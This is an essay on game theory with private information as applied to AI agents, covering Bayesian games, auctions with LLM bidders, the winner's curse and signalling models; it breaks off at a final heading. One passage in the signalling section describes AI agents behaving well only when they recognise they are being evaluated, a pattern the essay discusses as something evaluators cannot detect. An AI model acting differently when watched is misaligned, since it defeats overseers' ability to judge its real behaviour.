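# Game theory of AI agents and people with private information, after Fudenberg and Tirole

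## Private information, types and prior beliefs

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A firm considering entering a market has to guess whether the firm already there will fight, and that firm has to guess what the entrant will do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed a systematic theory of such situations in 1944. For the next twenty years, the theory dealt almost entirely with players who know one another's aims, which is rare in real life. A bidder at an auction, for example, knows what a painting is worth to her but can only guess what it is worth to the other bidders. Economists model such cases as games with incomplete information.

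The standard textbook treatment is Fudenberg and Tirole's *Game Theory* (1991). It covers games in which players move simultaneously, then games in which they move in sequence, then both kinds again with private information, and finally advanced topics. Economists have recently begun to apply this theory to AI agents, which are software systems, today usually running on a language model, that choose actions in an interaction, often on behalf of a person or organization called the principal. The textbook models seem to fit such agents. For example, an agent negotiating to buy a used car knows its principal's price limit, and the seller's agent does not. It is harder to say whether the models fit well enough to predict what these agents do, and much of the answer depends on what one puts into the models.

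### Players, payoffs and strategies

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Manea, 2017) starts with the prisoners' dilemma, in which two suspects in separate cells can each stay silent or testify against the other. If both stay silent, they get 1 each, and if both testify, they get 0. If only one testifies, that one gets 2 and the other gets −1. Testifying is called a dominant strategy because it gives a higher payoff whatever the other suspect does (2 rather than 1 if the other stays silent, and 0 rather than −1 if the other testifies).

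Most games have no dominant strategy, so a player has to form expectations about what the others will do. A best response is a strategy that gives the player the highest expected payoff given those expectations. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to everyone else's, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Sometimes players must randomize to reach an equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. For any fixed pair of choices, the loser would do better by switching. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability one half. This is a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each of a player's possible choices.

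An information set is a group of decision points that a player cannot tell apart when its turn comes. A poker player who has not seen the opponent's hand could be at any of many decision points, and has to act the same way at all of them. A strategy therefore assigns one action to each information set rather than to each state of the world.

### Harsanyi's construction

A poker player has imperfect information, because she knows the rules and stakes but can't see how the cards were dealt. Incomplete information is ignorance of the game itself, above all of the other players' payoffs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, insisted on the difference and explained why theorists had made so little progress with unknown payoffs. If firm 1 does not know firm 2's payoffs, its choice depends on what it expects them to be, on what it thinks firm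 2 expects firm 1's payoffs to be, on what it thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's expectation, and so on without end. These expectations can be written as probability distributions over probability distributions, but hardly anyone could work with the result.

Harsanyi modeled private information as the result of a chance move at the start of the game. A player's type is everything it privately knows that bears on the game, such as its costs and its information about its rivals. Before play begins, chance draws a type for every player from one joint probability distribution, the common prior, which all the players know. Each player sees only its own type. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities of the other players' types, dividing the prior probability of each combination of types that includes its own by the prior probability of its own type. It then picks the action with the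 highest expected payoff. This turns uncertainty about a rival's payoffs into uncertainty about a chance move, like the deal in poker, which game theorists already knew how to analyze.

Suppose two firms can each have high or low costs, and their common prior puts probability 0.4 on both being high, 0.4 on both being low, and 0.1 on each of the two mixed cases. A firm that finds its own cost is high puts probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 on its rival's cost being high. It also knows that a high-cost rival would put 0.8 on facing a high-cost firm, while a low-cost rival would put 0.2 on it. Every further layer of expectations follows from the same four probabilities, so the endless regress doesn't have to be specified layer by layer. The firms' beliefs can differ only because they have observed different things.

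Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, calls the draw of types a metaphor, since nobody supposes that the firms were once ignorant of their own costs. An odd consequence of the draw is that a strategy has to specify an action for every type a player might have had, including the ones it does not have. Slantchev (2008), in *Game Theory*, explains that the rival cannot see the player's type and responds to what it expects each type to do, so the actions specified for the absent types represent what the rival expects of them. The strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium when every type of every player best responds to the other players' strategies, given its beliefs about their types.

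### An entry game with an unknown building cost

An incumbent decides whether to build a plant, and at the same time an entrant decides whether to enter the market. Building costs the incumbent either 3 or 0, and only the incumbent knows which. Each cell of the table lists the incumbent's payoff first.

| | Entrant enters | Entrant stays out |
|---|---|---|
| High cost, builds | 0, −1 | 2, 0 |
| High cost, does not build | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
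| Low cost, builds | 3, −1 | 5, 0 |
| Low cost, does not build | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |

For the high-cost type, not building is dominant because it yields 2 rather than 0 if the entrant enters, and 3 rather than 2 if the entrant stays out. For the low-cost type, building is dominant because it yields 3 rather than 2 if the entrant enters, and 5 rather than 3 if the entrant stays out. The incumbent has two information sets, one for each cost, while the entrant has only one. The entrant knows what each type will do but not which type it faces. If p is the prior probability of a high cost, entering gives the entrant an expected payoff of p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1, and staying out gives it 0. So it enters if p is above 1/2 and stays out if p is below.

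The answer is this simple only because neither type of incumbent has to guess what the entrant will do. Slantchev works through a version in which building pays the low-cost type less: 1.5 if the entrant comes in and 3.5 if it does not. Not building still pays 2 and 3, so the low-cost incumbent now prefers to build only if it puts the chance of entry below 1/2, and each firm has to forecast the other. When p is above 1/2, there is one equilibrium, in which neither type builds and the entrant enters. When p is below 1/2, there are three. In the first, neither type builds and the entrant enters. In the second, the low-cost type builds and the entrant stays out. In the third, the low-cost type builds with probability 1/(2(1 − p)), which is 2/3 at p = 1/4, and the entrant enters with probability 1/2. So when p is below 1/2, someone who knew the payoffs and the prior exactly, and knew that both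 firms were perfectly rational, still could not say whether the entrant would enter.

### Whose payoffs an AI agent has

The table for the entry game gives the players' payoffs, but someone has to supply the payoffs for an AI agent, and it is not obvious where to get them.

Hadfield and Koh (2025) conclude in *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI agents may well be optimizers, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Economists can apply their usual tools to AI systems because developers build them to achieve objectives with the actions and information available, much as economics describes a person or a firm. But nobody writes down the objective of a language model. Training first rewards it for predicting the next word, later rounds reward answers that human evaluators would score highly or that fit a list of principles, and hidden prompts adjust the product again. Hadfield and Koh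 compare the designer's reward to an incomplete contract, which cannot provide for every case.

They also argue against simply relabelling the humans in existing models as AIs. Experiments had found that language models choose much as an expected-payoff maximizer would, but little work had examined whether the models hold stable beliefs or how they revise them. Small departures from human behaviour might also grow large once many agents respond to one another. And software can do things that people cannot, such as reading an opponent's source code before choosing a move or deciding what to remember.

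An AI agent has only what its principal managed to convey, so the principal's payoffs may not describe the agent's choices accurately, though they are the natural ones to use in the model because the principal lives with the result. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. An agent given the prompt matched 71% of their later choices, and one given the earlier choices matched 74%. Both agents therefore chose differently from their principals more than a quarter of the time in this simple setting, though some of the gap may come from the subjects' own inconsistency.

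One could instead use the payoffs stated in the prompt, but prompts leave a great deal out. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) point out in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that an agent's preferences depend on its instructions in most settings, so the analysis still has to include the prompt. However, a principal who asks for a good price on a car may not say that the budget is a secret, and the agent could then give an answer that is honest and useful to the other side but costs the principal money. *Loyal Agents* (2026) notes that the usual training objectives do not specify how an agent should protect its principal's strategic interests while it exchanges the information a task requires.

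Dispositions left by training fill the gaps. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) calls such dispositions "strategic personalities", which differ by provider and which capability benchmarks do not detect. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) measures them in five games. Two summary scores, which it interprets as competitiveness and trust in the opponent, account for 69% of the differences between models.

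A prompt can shift these dispositions, but it does not fully determine an agent's payoffs. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave language models 24 personas with different priorities among the model's own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The models played three games about shared money or resources and took 15 standard tests of preferences. The researchers then estimated from these choices how much weight each consideration carried. The personas broadly shifted the weights in the intended direction, with exceptions that varied by model and by game. Weights estimated from the standard tests did not consistently predict play, but a statistical model fitted to play in one game carried over, at least in part, to another. Watching an agent play therefore gives better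 evidence of its payoffs than standard tests do.

A language model may not have preferences at all. Bergemann and colleagues allow for a literal reading of "AI preferences", in which they are the rewards of training, and a weaker one, in which the term is shorthand for coherent choices. The weaker reading is enough for game theory, which only requires that an agent choose as if it were maximizing something.

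Choosing an agent's payoffs can itself be a move in the game. Hadfield and Koh consider principals who first choose what their agents will care about and then let the agents bargain. Principals usually do better with negotiators who are less desperate for a deal, and they can in principle make software as stubborn as they like. If they all reason this way, deals that would have benefited both sides may fall through.

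### Types and priors for software

In an auction for a painting, a bidder's type can be a single number, the painting's value to her. If an AI agent bids for her, its type includes that number and more. Bergemann and colleagues define an AI agent's type as the actions it can carry out, its payoffs, its beliefs about the state of the world, and the information it will receive before it acts. Harsanyi had already allowed for players who do not know what their opponents can do, by treating an unavailable action as one with an extremely low payoff. Bergemann and colleagues keep ability separate from payoffs because an agent can hide an ability it has but cannot fake one it lacks.

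The theory assumes that a player knows its own type, but this only requires that the player's actions can vary with its type. A neural network can meet this requirement even if it cannot accurately describe its type when asked, and even if its builders cannot determine its aims from its parameters.

A common prior is harder to obtain. In Harsanyi's account, which suits software fairly well, chance picks the players from large populations of possible players, and everybody knows how common each type is. AI agents come from something like a population, since a limited number of models are in use, and a seller could use studies of the kind just described to estimate what share of buyers' agents are competitive or trusting. The seller would still not know the principals' valuations and private instructions, which no test of the model can reveal. The other agent may also start from different estimates,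 since its beliefs come from its training data and its prompt. Bergemann and colleagues' model allows the designer and the agent to disagree about how likely each state of the world is, provided they agree on which states are possible.

Slantchev's version of the entry game shows what can go wrong without a common prior. Suppose the entrant assigns probability 0.7 to the incumbent having a high cost, and so is certain to enter. A low-cost incumbent who knows this does not build, and gets 2. If the incumbent wrongly thinks the entrant's probability is 0.3, it may build, expecting the entrant to stay out, and get only 1.5, even though both firms responded sensibly to their beliefs. A theorem by Battigalli shows that the problem is general. If the analyst may assign the players any beliefs, without a common prior, equilibrium rules out only the actions that could be ruled out without using equilibrium,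 by repeatedly eliminating those that no reasonable belief supports. In this game, the only prediction left is that the high-cost type does not build.

Harsanyi knew that the common prior assumption was strong. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, he argued for using it unless there are special reasons not to, and showed that the theory can be extended to cases without a common prior. There seems to be such a reason when two agents come from different developers and each has a prompt the other has never seen.

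### Forecast and yardstick

Economists have used equilibrium in two ways. The scientific background to the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics credits Harsanyi, John Nash and Reinhard Selten with adding to the "predictive power" of game theory. This treats an equilibrium as a forecast of what players will do. In *Games with incomplete information*, Harsanyi (1995) presented the theory as a help in defining rational behaviour. On that view, an equilibrium is a standard for judging play. Players who depart from it have played less well than they could have, which does not refute the theory, and one can calculate how much payoff they lost.

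The right payoffs to use depend on the purpose. Judging how well an agent serves its principal requires the principal's payoffs, whatever the agent itself pursues. Forecasting the agent's next move requires the payoffs inferred from its behaviour, along with its habits and lapses. For example, when Abels and colleagues estimated preferences together with short-sighted planning, repetition and random slips, their model predicted new choices better than a benchmark that assumed optimal planning.

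Suppose an AI agent runs the high-cost incumbent in the first version of the entry game and builds the plant. The equilibrium predicted the wrong action, but it still provides a standard for judging the agent's choice. The agent's principal loses 2 if the entrant came in and 1 if it stayed out. Because not building was better whatever the entrant did, no belief about the entrant can justify the decision. The agent either made a mistake or was pursuing something other than the payoffs in the table. In Slantchev's version, a low-cost incumbent that builds and then faces an entrant loses only half a point, and it may simply have guessed wrong about the entrant.

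## Sealed bids and Bayesian Nash equilibrium

The entry game gave each firm two actions to choose from. A bidder in an auction can name any amount, and its type, here the value it puts on the item, can be any number in a range. The equilibrium condition is still the same. Take a player of type t who is considering action a, and write t′ for the other players' types and a′ for their actions. The player's expected payoff is

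U(a | t) = Σ p(t′ | t) × σ(a′ | t′) × u(a, a′; t, t′),

where the sum runs over every combination of t′ and a′. The first term is the probability the player assigns to the others' types once it knows its own. The second is the probability that players of those types choose a′ under their strategies, and the third is the resulting payoff. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, state the condition for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in these terms: every action that a type might take must give that type the highest U available. When types form a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum.

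### First-price auctions

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) uses this format to model AI providers competing to answer a user's prompt. A bidder that offers its full value gains nothing by winning. Offering less makes winning profitable but less likely.

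Suppose there are n bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and suppose every rival bids the same fraction c of its value. A bid of b beats a particular rival if that rival's value is below b/c, which has probability b/c. It beats all n − 1 rivals with probability (b/c)ⁿ⁻¹, so a bidder with value v expects to earn

(v − b) × (b/c)ⁿ⁻¹.

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives (n − 1)(v − b) = b, so b = v(n − 1)/n. If all rivals bid (n − 1)/n of their values, each bidder's best response is to do the same, so this is an equilibrium. Each bidder offers half their value when there are two bidders, two-thirds when there are three, and nine-tenths when there are ten.

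For example, suppose a bidder with a value of 0.8 faces one rival, who bids half its own value. A bid of 0.4 wins 80% of the time and earns 0.4 when it wins, for an expected payoff of 0.32. A bid of 0.3 wins 60% of the time and earns 0.5, for an expected payoff of 0.30. A bid of 0.5 always wins but earns only 0.3. So bidding 25% too much lowers this bidder's expected payoff by only about 6%.

*Open vs. Sealed* (2026) explains the formula more intuitively. In equilibrium, a bidder bids what it expects its strongest rival's value to be, given that it wins. If the bidder with value 0.8 wins, its rival's value lies between 0 and 0.8, and the average of that range is 0.4.

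### Second-price auctions

To use the first-price formula, a bidder has to know how many rivals it has, how their values are distributed and how they bid. A bidder in a second-price auction doesn't need to know any of this. The highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid, and each bidder's best strategy is to bid its value.

Suppose an item in a second-price auction is worth 30 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is 27, any bid above 27 wins at a price of 27, so bidding 30 earns 3 and bidding 25 earns nothing. If the highest rival bid is 33, bidding 30 earns nothing, while bidding 35 wins the item at a loss of 3. A bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price it pays, and bidding 30 wins exactly when winning is profitable. Truthful bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, so we don't have to assume a common prior, which is helpful when the bidders are AI agents from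 different developers.

The seller expects the same revenue in equilibrium under either rule. With two bidders, the lower value averages 1/3, which is the expected price in the second-price auction. The higher value averages 2/3, and in the first-price auction the bidder with the higher value bids half of that value, so the expected price is also 1/3.

### When winning is bad news

These bidders all know what the item is worth to them. In a common-value auction, the item is worth about the same to every bidder, but none of them knows exactly how much that is. When companies bid for an oil field, for example, each has only its own estimate of how much oil there is.

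Eyster and Rabin describe an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars that each held $8.00 in coins to students. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Winners lost money on average even though the group as a whole had guessed too low. This effect is called the winner's curse, and it occurs because the people who win such auctions tend to be those who overestimated the most.

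Suppose each estimate can miss the true value by up to ε in either direction, with every error equally likely. Individual estimates are right on average, but the highest of n estimates is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. If ε is 12 and a bidder's estimate of 100 is the highest of four, the item is worth 92.8 on average. If it is the highest of seven, the item is worth 91 on average.

In a first-price auction of this kind, the equilibrium bid is the estimate minus ε, or 88, apart from a correction that is negligible unless the estimate is near the end of the possible range. With four bidders, 7.2 of the 12 subtracted allows for the winner's estimate tending to be too high, and 4.8 is profit. With seven, the allowance is 9 and the profit is 3. Adding bidders reduces the profit by exactly as much as it increases the allowance, so the bid stays the same.

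A bidder that overlooks the bad news in winning still bids below its estimate of 100, but does not first lower the estimate. If everyone makes this mistake, the winner bids 94 against three rivals and loses 1.2 on average. Against six rivals, it bids about 96.6 and loses about 5.6. With only two rivals, the same mistake leads to a bid of 92 for an item worth 94 on average, a gain of 2.

### Cursed equilibrium

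Eyster and Rabin built a general model of this mistake. Their players correctly predict how often rivals take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the rivals know. The formula for expected payoff changes in one place, where

χ × σ̄(a′) + (1 − χ) × σ(a′ | t′)

replaces σ(a′ | t′). Here σ̄(a′) is the average probability of a′ across all the types the rivals might have, and χ runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the model is ordinary Bayesian Nash equilibrium. At 1 a player sees no connection between what rivals do and what they know.

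Suppose a used car is for sale at $1,000. It is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. Only the seller knows which it is. The seller will sell at this price only if the car is a lemon, so a rational buyer refuses. A cursed buyer puts probability χ/2 on getting a good car, values the car at $1,500χ, and buys if χ is above 2/3.

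The model fits much of the laboratory evidence on people. Eyster and Rabin estimated χ using data from auctions that John Kagel and Dan Levin ran in the 1980s. With ε at 12, their estimates were 0.42 for groups of four and 0.43 for groups of seven. Their bidding formula then gives the winner an expected profit of about 2.3 in a group of four and an expected loss of about 0.7 in a group of seven. The actual results were a profit of 2.75 and a loss of 1.41. People did worse in the larger groups, but apparently not because they were more confused.

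A second experiment, by Christopher Avery and Kagel, helps rule out simple overeagerness to win. Two bidders each saw a number between 1 and 4, and the item was worth the sum of the two numbers. Under second-price rules, the equilibrium bid is twice one's own number, x. A fully cursed bidder adds the other number's average to its own and bids x + 2.5, which is too high when x is below 2.5 and too low when x is above 2.5. Inexperienced subjects' bids followed the line 2.95 + 1.00x, close to full cursedness. More experienced subjects' bids followed 2.02 + 1.31x, which is closer to equilibrium. In another version, one bidder received an extra 1 for winning. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) notes that this bidder won only 62–71% of the auctions, though it should win all of them in equilibrium.

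Professionals may make the same mistake. Eyster and Rabin cite a study of oil and gas leases in which 13 of 18 firms would have earned more by scaling down all their bids.

Cursedness cannot fully explain overbidding, however. Bids in Kagel and Levin's three-person groups were higher than even full cursedness allows. People also overbid when they know their own values. In that case the model makes the same predictions as ordinary equilibrium, because a rival's information doesn't affect what the item is worth to the bidder. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Level-k Auctions*, try to explain both kinds of overbidding by assuming that people reason only a few steps ahead about one another. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) suggests that people are more likely to overlook the information in a rival's action when they have not seen the action, as in a sealed-bid auction.

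### Language models as bidders

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran more than 1,000 auctions with language models and compared the results with experiments on people. They tested three large models without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash), the reasoning model GPT-5-mini and the small model Llama-3-8B. Usually, three copies of the same model bid against each other, with instructions to maximize expected profit.

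Four of the seven formats combined first-price or second-price rules with private or common values. A fifth was a second-price auction with related private values, so a bidder with a high value should expect its rivals to have high values too. The other two were ascending clocks, in which the price rises until one bidder is left. In the open clock, bidders could see when others dropped out.

The table gives the average distance between bids and the theoretical benchmark, as a percentage of the average benchmark bid. The common-value rows use a different scale, so they are comparable only with each other. A dash means there were fewer than ten usable bids.

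| Format | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |
| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Closed clock, related values | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
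| Second-price, private values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Open clock, related values | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |

The three large models without extended reasoning made their largest errors in roughly the same formats as people did. When the five private-value formats are ranked by error size, GPT-4o's ranking matches the human one on eight of the ten pairs. Llama-3-8B's ranking reversed the human order in the three formats with enough data, and GPT-5-mini's errors there were too small for their order to mean much.

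The models' errors matched people's less well in size, and often in direction. In the second-price private-value auction, about 92% of the human bids that differed from the bidder's true value were too high. Among the models' bids that differed, 81% of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were too low, while about two-thirds of Claude's were too high.

Shah and colleagues also varied the number of bidders in common-value auctions with GPT-4o.

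| Bidders | Winner's average profit, first-price | Winners who made a profit, first-price | Winner's average profit, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 |

These losses are better evidence of a mistake than the common-value percentages in the first table. The item was worth between 20 and 29 and estimates could be off by up to 20, which is too much noise for the simple bidding formula to apply. But a bidder can always avoid losing money by bidding almost nothing, so losing money on average is a mistake whatever the exact equilibrium is.

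The comparison with people's losses is less clear. Shah and colleagues, citing Kagel and Levin's experiments, report that people lost $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven. But Eyster and Rabin's table of results from the same experiments shows winners making money in every four-bidder condition and losing it in two of the three seven-bidder conditions. EconPort, an online resource on experimental economics, also reports that people with some experience made money in groups of three or four. Profits generally fell as groups grew, for both people and GPT-4o, but experienced people, unlike the model, seem to have avoided losses in small groups.

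### A right ranking and a wrong level

Equilibrium theory predicts no errors in any auction format, so it does not explain the ranking of errors. It does predict that winners earn less when there are more bidders. GPT-4o's results moved in that direction, but its losses grew, whereas the theory predicts a shrinking profit. This is enough to warn a principal that sending such an agent into a larger auction is riskier, but not enough to set the agent's budget or forecast the seller's revenue. Shah and colleagues similarly recommend using language models to simulate people when comparing auction designs, but not when predicting how far people will stray from theory.

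Even when a model's errors rank auction formats by difficulty correctly, the ranking can arise for the wrong reason. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) found that GPT-4o bid on average 82% of its value under first-price rules and 88% under both second-price and third-price rules, so its bids varied little with the payment rule. Suppose a bidder always offers 85% of its value. With three bidders, that is 27.5% above the first-price equilibrium and 15% below the second-price equilibrium, so first-price auctions look harder, as they do for people. With five bidders, the first-price equilibrium rises to 80% of value. The same bid is then only about 6% above equilibrium in the first-price auction but still 15% below it in the second-price auction, which reverses the ranking. The human figures for these two formats come from groups of at least five, so part of the model's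 agreement with people may be an accident of group size.

The distance between bids also doesn't show how much a mistake reduces profit. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025), language models acted as sellers in second-price auctions and set the lowest price they would accept. The models' minimum prices averaged between 16 and 23, compared with 27 for people, and varied much less. Yet the models' average profits per round were between 33.0 and 34.5, compared with 32.8 for people.

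Equilibrium predicts newer models' bids much better, at least when values are private. Zhu and colleagues found that bids by GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from the models' true values by an average of only $0.03 in ordinary second-price auctions, where values ran up to $49. When the researchers described the same rule as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70. In many of those cases, it had correctly worked out the equilibrium of a first-price auction instead. GPT-5 mini, almost perfect with private values, still made large errors with common values, which are a harder test. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) found that small reasoning models lost most of their value in bidding tasks after they had already done the hard part and written down what the best option was worth.

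## Costly signals and what observers infer from them

Bidders in a sealed-bid auction all move at once, so none can learn from a rival's bid before bidding. When one player moves first, the other can treat that move as evidence. An employer who receives a carefully tailored job application may conclude that the applicant is able, and applicants who expect this have a reason to tailor their applications. The signalling game is the simplest model of such situations.

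A signalling game has a sender and a receiver. The sender knows its type and chooses a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the type, and then chooses an action. Each player's payoff can depend on the type, the signal and the action.

### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Bayesian Nash equilibrium is too permissive for this game. A receiver's strategy could include an absurd response to a signal that nobody sends, and the response would cost the receiver nothing because the occasion for it never arises. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium closes this gap by adding beliefs, which are the probabilities that the receiver assigns to the sender's types after each signal. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, state two requirements:

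1. Every type of sender chooses a signal that maximizes its expected payoff given the receiver's strategy. After every signal, including those that no type sends, the receiver chooses an action that maximizes its expected payoff given its beliefs.
2. After any signal s that some type does send, the receiver's beliefs follow Bayes' rule:

μ(t | s) = p(t) × σ(s | t) / Σ p(t′) × σ(s | t′)

Here p(t) is the prior probability of type t, σ(s | t) is the probability that type t sends s, and the sum runs over all types. If no type sends s, the signal is off the equilibrium path and the sum is zero. As Rasmusen (2005) notes in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero, so the definition lets the receiver hold any belief about the sender's type. The same problem with unexpected moves arises in longer games, which need a more careful definition.

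In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a signal that no other type sends, so the receiver learns the type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal and the receiver learns nothing about the type. Equilibria in between are semi-separating, usually because some type randomizes. If trustworthy and untrustworthy agents both behave well whenever they know that someone is watching, their good behaviour does not change the observer's prior belief about their type. For this reason, *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that perfect compliance under a recognizable evaluation does not determine the policy behind it.

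### Spence's model with two qualities

Michael Spence's 1973 model explained how education could raise wages even if it taught nothing useful. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) analyses a version with two types of worker. This version applies equally well to service providers who can buy certification.

A provider has quality 1 or 2, and only the provider knows which. Customers compete for its services, so they pay a price equal to the quality they expect. The provider can buy any amount e of certification, at a cost of e divided by the provider's quality. Certification does not improve the service, but the same amount costs a low-quality provider twice as much as a high-quality one.

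Suppose low-quality providers buy no certification and high-quality providers buy an amount e. Customers then pay 1 to a provider without certification and 2 to one with it. A low-quality provider earns 1 without certification and 2 − e by imitating the high-quality providers, so it stays uncertified if e is at least 1. A high-quality provider earns 2 − e/2 with certification and 1 without, so it buys if e is at most 2. Every e from 1 to 2 therefore supports a separating equilibrium, as long as customers infer low quality from any other amount. At e = 1, the low-quality provider earns 1 and the high-quality provider earns 1.5. At e = 2, both earn 1, because certification costs the high-quality provider as much as it adds to the price.

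Pooling is also possible. Let p be the prior probability of low quality. If nobody buys certification, customers pay every provider 2 − p. If customers would attribute any certification to a low-quality provider, buying it would cost money and lower the provider's price to 1, so nobody buys it. Customers never have to revise this belief because no certified provider appears.

In a semi-separating equilibrium, some low-quality providers imitate high-quality ones. Suppose the two qualities are equally common, all high-quality providers buy 0.8 of certification, and low-quality providers buy the same amount with probability 1/4. One certified provider in five then has low quality, so customers pay a certified provider 1.8. A low-quality provider earns 1.8 − 0.8 = 1 with certification and 1 without it, so it is willing to randomize.

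The model so far predicts almost nothing about how much certification providers will buy. Most of these equilibria depend on what customers would infer if a provider bought an amount that no provider buys in equilibrium.

### The intuitive criterion

In 1987, In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed the intuitive criterion, a restriction on such beliefs. Rasmusen illustrates it with students applying to an economics PhD program. Ninety percent of potential applicants hate economics and ten percent love it. If the university admits a hater, it and the student each lose 10, and if it admits a lover, each gains 20. A rejected applicant loses 1 for the trouble of applying.

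In one equilibrium, nobody applies. The university would reject any applicant because it would still assume a 90% chance that the applicant is a hater, which makes admission worth −7 on average. But a hater would be 10 worse off even if admitted, so only a lover could gain by applying. A university that reasons this way admits anyone who applies, so lovers apply and the equilibrium no longer holds.

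The first step of the general test is to find the types that could do at least as well as in equilibrium by sending the unexpected signal, if the receiver responded as favourably as any belief could justify. The second is to assume that only those types send the signal. If one of them would then be certain to gain by sending it, the equilibrium fails.

In the pooling equilibrium among providers with p = 1/4, everyone earns 1.75. Suppose a provider unexpectedly buys 0.4 of certification. Customers could pay at most 2, so a low-quality provider would earn at most 1.6, less than 1.75, while a high-quality provider could earn 1.8. By the criterion, customers must conclude that the provider has high quality and pay 2. High-quality providers therefore prefer to buy, and pooling fails. Zeng shows that any purchase between p and 2p has this effect.

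The same test removes the wasteful separating equilibria. If high-quality providers buy 1.5, they earn 1.25. A low-quality provider that bought 1.2 would earn at most 0.8, less than the 1 it already earns. Customers must therefore attribute a purchase of 1.2 to a high-quality provider, who would earn 1.4 by switching to it. The test also removes the semi-separating equilibrium, leaving only separation at e = 1. A purchase below 1 could tempt a low-quality provider if customers paid 2 for it, so customers may still suspect that a low-quality provider made it.

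### Objections and rival criteria

This outcome does not depend on p, which is strange when low quality is rare. If one provider in a hundred has low quality, pooling gives everyone 1.99. The criterion still selects separation, which leaves both types worse off, with 1 for the low-quality provider and 1.5 for the high-quality one. If there were no low-quality providers, the high-quality provider's payoff would jump from 1.5 to 2.

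Joseph Stiglitz objected that the argument against pooling is also inconsistent, because it changes what customers believe about certified providers but not about uncertified ones. With p = 1/4, suppose customers expect high-quality providers to buy 0.4. They should then infer that an uncertified provider has low quality and pay it 1. Low-quality providers would then buy 0.4 too, because imitation would earn them 1.6. If both types buy, customers pay certified providers only 1.75, and a high-quality provider ends up with 1.55, so it would have done better not to buy certification in the first place. Cho and Kreps knew of the objection and conceded that their criterion was "not completely intuitive".

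Zeng's alternative compares whole equilibria, so that beliefs about certified and uncertified providers are always consistent with each other. In the two-type model, it selects the outcome the high-quality provider prefers, which is pooling if p is at most 1/2 and separation at e = 1 otherwise.

With more than two types, Zeng's argument works by unravelling. Suppose qualities 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45. If all three types pool, each earns 2.1. In another equilibrium, the top two types buy the same certification, and the middle type earns 1.85 and the top type 2.13. The middle type would earn more by pooling, but once the top type leaves the pool, customers pay those who remain only 1.36, so the middle type buys the certification too. This reasoning selects a unique outcome in games like Spence's, though Zeng acknowledges that it can cycle in some other games.

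The choice of criterion can determine a model's main conclusion. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies a borrower who may default, in which case a court gives the lender the borrower's assets. If lenders knew the value of those assets, a borrower with assets worth 0.24 could credibly offer 20% interest and earn 0.16, while one with assets worth 0.75 or more could offer 50% and earn 0.25. When only the borrower knows, Li proves that every equilibrium passing the intuitive criterion gives all borrowers what the one with the least valuable assets would get, however rare that borrower is. In earlier models of repeated relationships, where equilibria were selected by how well they served the parties, this kind of private information did shape contracts. Li suggests that the difference comes from either the repetition or the selection method.

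### Equilibria that learning can reach

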